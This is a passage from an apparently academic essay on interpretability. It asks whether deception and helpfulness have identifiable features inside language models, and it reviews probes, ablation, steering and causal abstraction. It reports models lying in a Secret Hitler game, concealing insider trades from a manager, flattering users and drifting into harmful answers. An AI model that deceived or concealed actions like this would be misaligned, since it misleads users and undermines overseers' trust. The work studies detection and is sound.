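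Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis also reinforced helpful and harmless answers, while steering them away made them more likely to take on other identities or write in a mystical style. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama's activations drifted away from the assistant end, and it eventually gave dangerous replies. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis reduced such behavior.

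Of these results, the axis comes closest to a helpfulness feature in several models, but it measures how near a model is to its default character. A model can misunderstand a question while fully in that character, or explain a tax form correctly while playing a pirate. Establishing that the axis tracks helpfulness would require showing that it separates useful from useless answers given in the same character, which Lu and colleagues did not set out to test.

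The assistant occupies a similar position among roles in each model, but its default character differs somewhat. The traits most similar to the default state included calm and methodical in Gemma, educational and earnest in Qwen, and patient and diplomatic in Llama.

Even within one model, the axis depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built the axis in each of 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. Its cosine with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili runs had 0.886, so chance variation between runs does not explain the lower cosines between languages.

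Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621. Yoo and colleagues also checked which words each axis makes the model more likely to write. In most languages, these included words for assistance or advice, such as "recommendations". They therefore think the representation is partly shared across languages.

The differences had a small effect on behavior. When the team steered the model away from the assistant end, using a language's own axis led to harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than using the English axis. An AI system translated all the prompts without human checks, and the model adopted roles less fully in languages with less text. Some of the variation may reflect worse translations or weaker role-play rather than a different assistant.

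Refusal is also related to helpfulness, since a model that refuses a reasonable request isn't helpful. Researchers find a refusal direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests just after the user's message, where the model is about to answer. The same comparison at the last word of the message gives a direction for whether the request is harmful. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions are close in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B but nearly perpendicular in late ones. They report the same general structure in five model families.

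A model can thus represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Neither direction measures helpfulness. The refusal direction tracks whether the model is about to decline, and declining to explain how to poison someone is not a failure to help in the sense that developers intend. The harmfulness direction tracks a property of the request. A model can politely try to answer a harmless question and still give a useless answer.

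A model's description of itself can also differ from its behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code. Three versions gave many harmful answers but always identified with a well-behaved AI system when asked to choose between two descriptions. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment.

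None of these studies isolates a helpfulness feature, in one model or across several. To isolate one, researchers would need pairs of answers that match in character, tone, length and willingness to comply, but where only one helps the user do what they are trying to do. They would then train a probe on one kind of task, such as fixing code, and test it on another, such as planning a trip. A probe that passed might still be detecting correctness, so some of the unhelpful answers should be true but irrelevant.

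### Several realizers or several kinds

If further work confirms that Llama uses one feature when it lies on instruction and another when it flatters a user, both features might fill the role of deception, as a waiter's corkscrew and a winged one both remove corks. Deception would then have more than one realizer in Llama. Alternatively, the word "deception" might cover two kinds of behavior with different causes and effects, as "jade" covers two minerals, in which case there would be no single role for the features to realize.

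We can't use a failed probe to choose between these two hypotheses, because under either one we would expect the two kinds of lie to have different directions. We have to find out whether the features have the same causes and effects. Under the role definition, deception depends on the model's own information and on whether a false belief in the hearer would serve the model's goals.

Researchers could vary each condition separately, by telling the model that the user will be grateful for corrections and by changing how strong its information against the user's view is. If flattery and instructed lies both depend on the model's information and goals in the way the role requires, they are probably one kind with two realizers. If the model agrees with users just as readily when it has no view of its own as when it has good evidence against them, flattery looks more like a habit of agreement,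 which would still mislead people but through a different kind of process.

The two features might also lead to a common later step, such as one that suppresses the true answer. Blocking that step would then stop both types of lie, which would favor the view that deception is a single kind. If training that made a model flatter users less had no effect on its other lies, and this happened in many models, that would be evidence against a single kind. A result from one model would not be enough, because separate realizers of a single kind can also be trained separately.

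The evidence so far points to different diagnoses in different cases. Luikham's directions changed deception in both settings, which suggests that instructed and spontaneous lies share some of their causes in Llama. Sycophantic answers and denials of dangerous knowledge look more like separate kinds, although some of the sycophantic answers may be honest changes of mind, and the probe may have failed on the denials because it was badly matched to them. Both diagnoses could also be right, if "deception" covers several kinds and one of those kinds has several realizers.

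For helpfulness, the second diagnosis is more plausible. Staying in the assistant character, complying with a request, recognizing harm and pleasing the user have different causes, and a model can do any of them without the others, so they are not alternative ways of filling one role. They may be parts of the larger role of furthering the user's aims, but then a direction for one part would not be what "helpfulness" refers to.

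## Experiments that remove or add a feature

If "deception" refers to a role, comparing directions or training probes isn't enough to show that a feature fills it. Two directions may match even though the model uses them differently, and a probe can succeed by reading a feature that the model doesn't use. To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it and see what else changes.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, summarize three conditions a state must meet to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Probes test only the first condition. Ablation and steering test the second, and features that meet the first condition often do badly on these tests. For example, Nyoma's lie direction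 neither caused nor prevented lies in Qwen, and the general truth direction of Ying and colleagues barely changed Llama's answers.

Removing a feature (ablation) tests whether a behavior depends on it, and adding the feature (steering) tests whether it is enough to produce the behavior. If a feature fills the role of deception in Llama, removing it should normally stop the lies, and adding it should produce lies that suit the situation. If the lies continue after one ablation, the model may still have used the feature, because a backup mechanism may have taken over when it was removed.

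### Removing a latent and its match

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li tested whether matched latents from two dictionaries have the same effect. Li used vision encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers, and not language models. The two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, cut an image into a grid of patches and compute an activation for each patch at every layer. Li trained five SAEs on the same layer with different seeds and compared them in three steps:

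1. Subtract one latent's contribution from the activation of every patch, run the later layers, and record how the encoder's output changes.
2. Start again, and subtract the contribution of the latent's match in another SAE.
3. Compare the two changes.

If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

with both sums taken over 500 images that no SAE had trained on. The error is 0 if the two changes are identical and 1 if removing the match does nothing. A pair passes at 0.25 or less, which means that the difference between the changes is at most half the size of the first change.

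Li tested 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings. A match is strong if the cosine is above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose use a similar standard to count a latent as shared.

| Setting | Pairs that passed | Strong matches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 304 (12%) | 208 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 1,057 (41%) | 281 of 1,338 |
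| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 1,790 (70%) | 226 of 2,016 |

Chance doesn't explain these passes. When the second SAE's decoder directions stayed random throughout training, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. In a check added after seeing the main results, Li paired each latent with another latent's match, and none of 4,608 pairs passed.

No weak match passed in these settings, so similar directions seem to be necessary for similar effects. They are not sufficient, since 41% of the strong matches failed at layer 6 of DINOv2. If language models are like these encoders in this respect, the share of latents that reappear under a new seed overstates the share that have the same effect. The size of that gap could be quite different in language models, because the pass rate varied so much between settings. The pass rate was 41% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, where Li developed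 the test. It was lower at layer 6 and higher with a dictionary half the size.

A latent could also fail because the second SAE had split it into several latents. Li therefore replaced the match with a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's latents, fitted to imitate the first latent. This added only 41 to 62 passes per setting, and at most 11 of the pairs with a weak match passed.

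That result is consistent with two dictionaries dividing the same subspace differently. In the earlier example with three axes, removing $e_1$ from an activation equal to $v_1$ subtracts $(\tfrac{2}{3}, 0, 0)$. Only $v_1$ is active in the second dictionary, so a weighted sum of contributions can subtract only a multiple of $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3})$. The replacement fails even though both dictionaries span the same space.

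Like any mismatch between dictionaries, a pair that fails the test isn't a case of multiple realizability. The test is also stricter than the role reply requires. Two realizers of deception could both make a model lie when a lie would serve its goal, but have different side effects, for example on its tone. Researchers comparing deception latents could measure how removing each one changes the rate of lying, as well as the whole output.

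### Similar directions with different effects

Li derived a formula that explains how a strong match can fail. Let $z_t$ and $z'_t$ be the values of the two latents on patch $t$, and let $d$ and $d'$ be their decoder directions, which have length 1. The squared difference between what the latents contribute is

$$\sum_t \|z'_t d' - z_t d\|^2 = \sum_t z_t'^2 + \sum_t z_t^2 - 2\,(d \cdot d')\sum_t z_t z'_t$$

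Dividing by $\sum_t z_t^2$ gives the error at the layer where the removal takes place:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of values, and $r$ is the size of the second list relative to the first. Comparisons of decoder directions measure only $c$. The value of $\rho$ depends on whether the latents are active in the same places and proportions.

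Suppose that two latents are equally strong overall ($r = 1$) and point almost the same way ($c = 0.98$). If $\rho = 0.95$, the error is

$$1 + 1 - 2 \cdot 0.98 \cdot 0.95 \approx 0.14$$

and the pair passes. If $\rho = 0.80$, the error is about 0.43 and the pair fails. In a language model, one latent might be active mainly on stories about swindlers and another, with nearly the same direction, mainly on the model's own false answers. Removing the first would change the stories, and removing the second would change the answers.

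Li also tested an extreme case in which each latent in a copy of an SAE kept its decoder direction but received a different latent's encoder. None of the 640 pairs passed, even though the decoder directions in every pair were identical.

For given directions and activity, the error in the formula is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. At the usual matching threshold of $c = 0.7$, the error is at least 0.51, even if the latents are active in exactly the same places. Reducing it to 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Two latents that only just count as shared therefore make noticeably different contributions to the activation.

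Later layers can shrink or enlarge a difference, so a small error at the edited layer doesn't guarantee a small one in the output. Li used the 0.25 limit at the edited layer to predict the outcome and was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One of those pairs had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 in the output, and the disagreement persisted on a new set of images.

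### Turning down deception latents

A more direct experiment is to turn down a latent labeled as deception while a model is lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues did this with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden teams. They wrote a transcript of the first rounds and had the model, which secretly leads one team, join at the decisive point, when the other players demand to know its team. The rules forbid lying, but the incoming president can pardon a liar, so lying is the easiest way to win. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

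In one version the teams were Snails and Slugs. Llama 3.3 70B, playing the leader of the Slugs, answered "I am a Snail". The researchers then searched a public dictionary for latents with labels related to deception and tried more than 100 of them, including "tactical deception and misdirection methods". They set latents to −1 and to +1 on the tool's scale, but the model kept lying. Turning down latents related to bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool was able to change what Llama wrote.

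The trials at +1 reveal little, because Llama was lying already. Its continued lying at −1 has at least three possible explanations.

One possible explanation for DeLeeuw and colleagues' result is that the labels are wrong and other latents control the lying. Two other findings give this some support. Luikham's directions, which came from comparing lies with honest answers rather than from labels, reduced fabrication in Llama 3.1 70B. In Claude 3 Sonnet, steering with a latent for openness and honesty made the model admit the truth. Steering seems able to control at least some lies, so the problem is more likely to be which latents DeLeeuw and colleagues chose.

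Another explanation is that Llama has several realizers of deception, and turning down one leaves the others working. A single mechanism spread over many latents would produce the same result, and DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the computation may be distributed. If either is true, turning down the right group of latents together should stop the lies, even though turning down any single latent does not. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would then need to test whether each latent in the group can produce lies without the others, which should be possible only if the latents are separate realizers.

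The third explanation is that the latents represent deception as a subject without producing it. I find this the most likely, because it also accounts for the success with bananas. Turning down a latent for a subject makes the model write less about that subject, but the model can still lie by writing "I am a Snail", which doesn't mention deception. The explanation also fits the results from Gemma, where most latents with such labels were inactive during the lies, so removing them would change nothing. The labels could then be accurate about the subject of a text but not about what the model is doing.

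Researchers could test this by turning down Llama's deception latents and asking it both to explain who is tricking whom in a story and to play the game. If Llama can no longer explain the trickery but still lies in the game, the latents represent deception without producing it. If it does both tasks as well as before, the labels are probably wrong even about what the latents represent.

The game is a narrow test of deception because its rules reward lying and the other players are fictional. A model could answer "I am a Snail" simply because that is the winning move.

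The team had more success with unlabeled latents. They gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading, and the overall pattern of latent activity separated responses that carried out a trade from refusals. However, a response can carry out an illegal trade without hiding it. In the smaller Llama model, the latents that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", which again describe a subject.

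### Moving a state from one input to another

A latent's role includes both its causes and its effects, but turning the latent down tests only some of the effects. Researchers can test both causes and effects with causal abstraction, a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for interpretability research. The theory compares a network with an algorithm, which here means a simple diagram of variables and how each depends on others. The network implements the algorithm if corresponding changes to both have corresponding results.

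In one task, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches ($V_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($V_2$), then outputs "yes" if $V_1 = V_2$ and "no" otherwise. For circle, circle, square, star, $V_1$ is true and $V_2$ is false, so the output is "no". For star, square, moon, moon, $V_1$ is false. If we put this value of $V_1$ into the first run and leave $V_2$ unchanged, both variables are false and the output becomes "yes".

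Researchers test a network by running it on both inputs, copying the part that supposedly corresponds to $V_1$ from the second run into the first, and checking whether the answer changes to "yes". They repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with this task in which no group of neurons corresponded to $V_1$ and $V_2$, but directions found by rotating the activation space did.

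The same procedure could test whether something in Llama fills the role of deception. The algorithm would have variables for the model's information, its goal and the state $D$, connected as the definition of deception requires. For example, Llama might hide an insider trade from its manager in one conversation and correctly tell a tourist when a museum opens in another. Researchers would copy the candidate for $D$ from the first conversation into the second. If the candidate fills the role, Llama should give the tourist a false opening time. If Llama starts writing about shares instead, the candidate carried the subject of the first conversation. If nothing changes, the candidate may have been only a sign of deception.

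A successful swap would also satisfy the third condition for representation. After the swap, Llama would be in a state that normally occurs when it has a reason to mislead, even though it had no such reason, and its answer would be wrong in the way we would expect from that mistake.

Causal abstraction is the closest experimental counterpart to Lewis's definitions. It adds a map from the states $B$, $G$ and $D$ to parts of the network, and it uses swaps to test the relations between those states. If Llama and Gemma both pass these tests with the same algorithm, their states fill the same role, even if their directions differ.

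### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Researchers usually convert the activation $h$ into new coordinates $\phi(h)$, swap some of them, and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. They train $\phi$ to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. The difficulty is that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, it can be far more complicated than the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that unrestricted maps make the test trivial. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it, under a few conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that real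 language models come close to meeting these conditions.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a distinct activation. A complicated enough map can identify the input from that activation, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and store it in a coordinate. After a swap, the map converts the new coordinates into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore performs the computation that the test is supposed to find in the network.

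The team also fitted algorithms to networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible map, it perfectly fitted Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the shapes task, flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy with small random networks.

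In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the accuracy of maps limited to rotations rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was almost perfect from the start of training. The flexible maps failed on sentences with new names, so they hadn't captured a general method for the task.

The theorem revives an old objection to functionalism. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, if implementation is defined loosely enough, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem is a stronger result, because its maps satisfy such causal requirements.

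Any model that lies at the right times could therefore pass the test for deception, however it works inside. This would include the imagined model whose separate habits of flattery, omission and overconfidence together mislead its users, provided its answers matched those of the algorithm. The role reading would then be hard to distinguish from behaviorism, the view that mental words describe only what a system does and not what happens inside it, even though functionalists meant to say more than that.

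### Several circuits for one behavior

Even without complicated maps, several incompatible explanations can fit one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects its inputs to its output.

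In one network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in an average of about 536 consistent ways. A second search started from two algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched their variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

XOR is a simple example because several well-known algorithms compute it. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and returns "true" if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and returns "true" if either check succeeds. Their intermediate steps differ, so the neurons would represent different things under each algorithm.

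As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the network's parts. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less unused capacity. A language model has to do far more with its capacity, so the toy networks may exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

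These results are a bigger problem for the realizer reading than for the role reading. Lewis's method identifies deception with $F_L$ only if nothing else in Llama fills the role. If many overlapping circuits pass the same test, that condition is false or at least unproven. On the role reading, any one of those circuits is enough. But if two different algorithms fit equally well, we also don't know which role the model fills.

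The criteria in these experiments could be stricter. A circuit that computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed may not be the one the intact network uses, just as a hospital's backup generator can power the lights but normally doesn't. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation of why the excluded parts don't matter. Alternatively, researchers could stop looking for a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to stop Llama from lying, but it doesn't settle what "deception" refers to.

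### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply to the triviality theorem is to allow only simple maps. The proof fails if $\phi$ has to be linear, a restriction that rules out the lookup trick but still allows rotating and stretching the space. Most experiments already restrict themselves to linear maps.

Restricting the test to linear maps assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. If Llama stored $D$ in a curved pattern, the test would miss it, and researchers would wrongly conclude that nothing fills the role. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, because the linear assumption is unproven, but a test that allows any map proves nothing. For now, this may matter little in practice. Researchers have found nonlinear codes in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that uses one for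 a variable in a computation.

A more serious problem is that linear maps can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how a map can join a direction that only distinguishes inputs to an unrelated one that only changes outputs. Suppose that a layer holds two numbers. The first, $s$, is 1 if the prompt mentions a secret and −1 if it doesn't, and later layers ignore it. The second, $t$, controls the answer, which is true when $t$ is negative and false when it is positive. Prompt A mentions no secret and prompt B mentions one, and the model answers both truthfully:

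$$A = (-1, -1), \qquad B = (1, -1)$$

Now a researcher uses the linear map $u = s$ and $w = t - 2s$, so that $t = w + 2u$. For prompt A, $u = -1$ and $w = 1$. The researcher replaces $u$ with its value from prompt B, which is 1, and leaves $w$ unchanged. Converting back gives $t = 1 + 2 = 3$, and the model answers falsely. The researcher could wrongly conclude that mentioning a secret makes the model lie, even though the model never uses $s$ and answered prompt B truthfully.

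This also happens in real models. *Parasite Features* describes a map for Pythia 1B that made a verb plural whenever the swapped value came from a sentence about a woman, although English verbs don't depend on gender. That result is implausible, but another one was plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 to the tens, because the units add up to more than 9. Researchers had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B has a feature for this step. A search using rotations failed to find it, but one using a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded, and swapping the feature's value changed the tens digit as expected. Yet when the team removed the two dimensions the map had found, Llama still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before.

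Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the ablation isn't conclusive, but it suggests that Llama doesn't normally use those dimensions to carry. So a swap that makes Llama lie to the tourist wouldn't be enough to show that something fills the role of deception. Removing the same feature should also reduce the lies Llama tells on its own. Limiting the maps to rotations would help but wouldn't solve the problem, since *Parasite Features* proves that rotations can also produce false matches, under stricter conditions.

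Geiger and colleagues propose a different safeguard. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any map works, because the map gives researchers control over the output. But most such matches explain nothing. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do in new cases, which the flexible maps that failed on new names don't do. Researchers could fit a map for deception on concealed trades, then test the swaps on deliberate underperformance and false denials without adjusting the map. A map that relies on accidental features of the concealed trades should fail in the other situations.

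Any such limit complicates the role reply. A rule that allows only linear maps excludes some realizers because of how they store information, which is the kind of detail that functionalists said doesn't matter. If Gemma stored $D$ along a line and another model stored it along a curve, and the later layers of both models used it in the same way, only Gemma would be capable of deception under the rule.

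A fairer rule would let the map depend on the model and allow any encoding that the model's later layers can read. Geiger and colleagues likewise expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system. But under this rule, researchers would need to know a lot about how each model works before testing whether anything in it fills the role.
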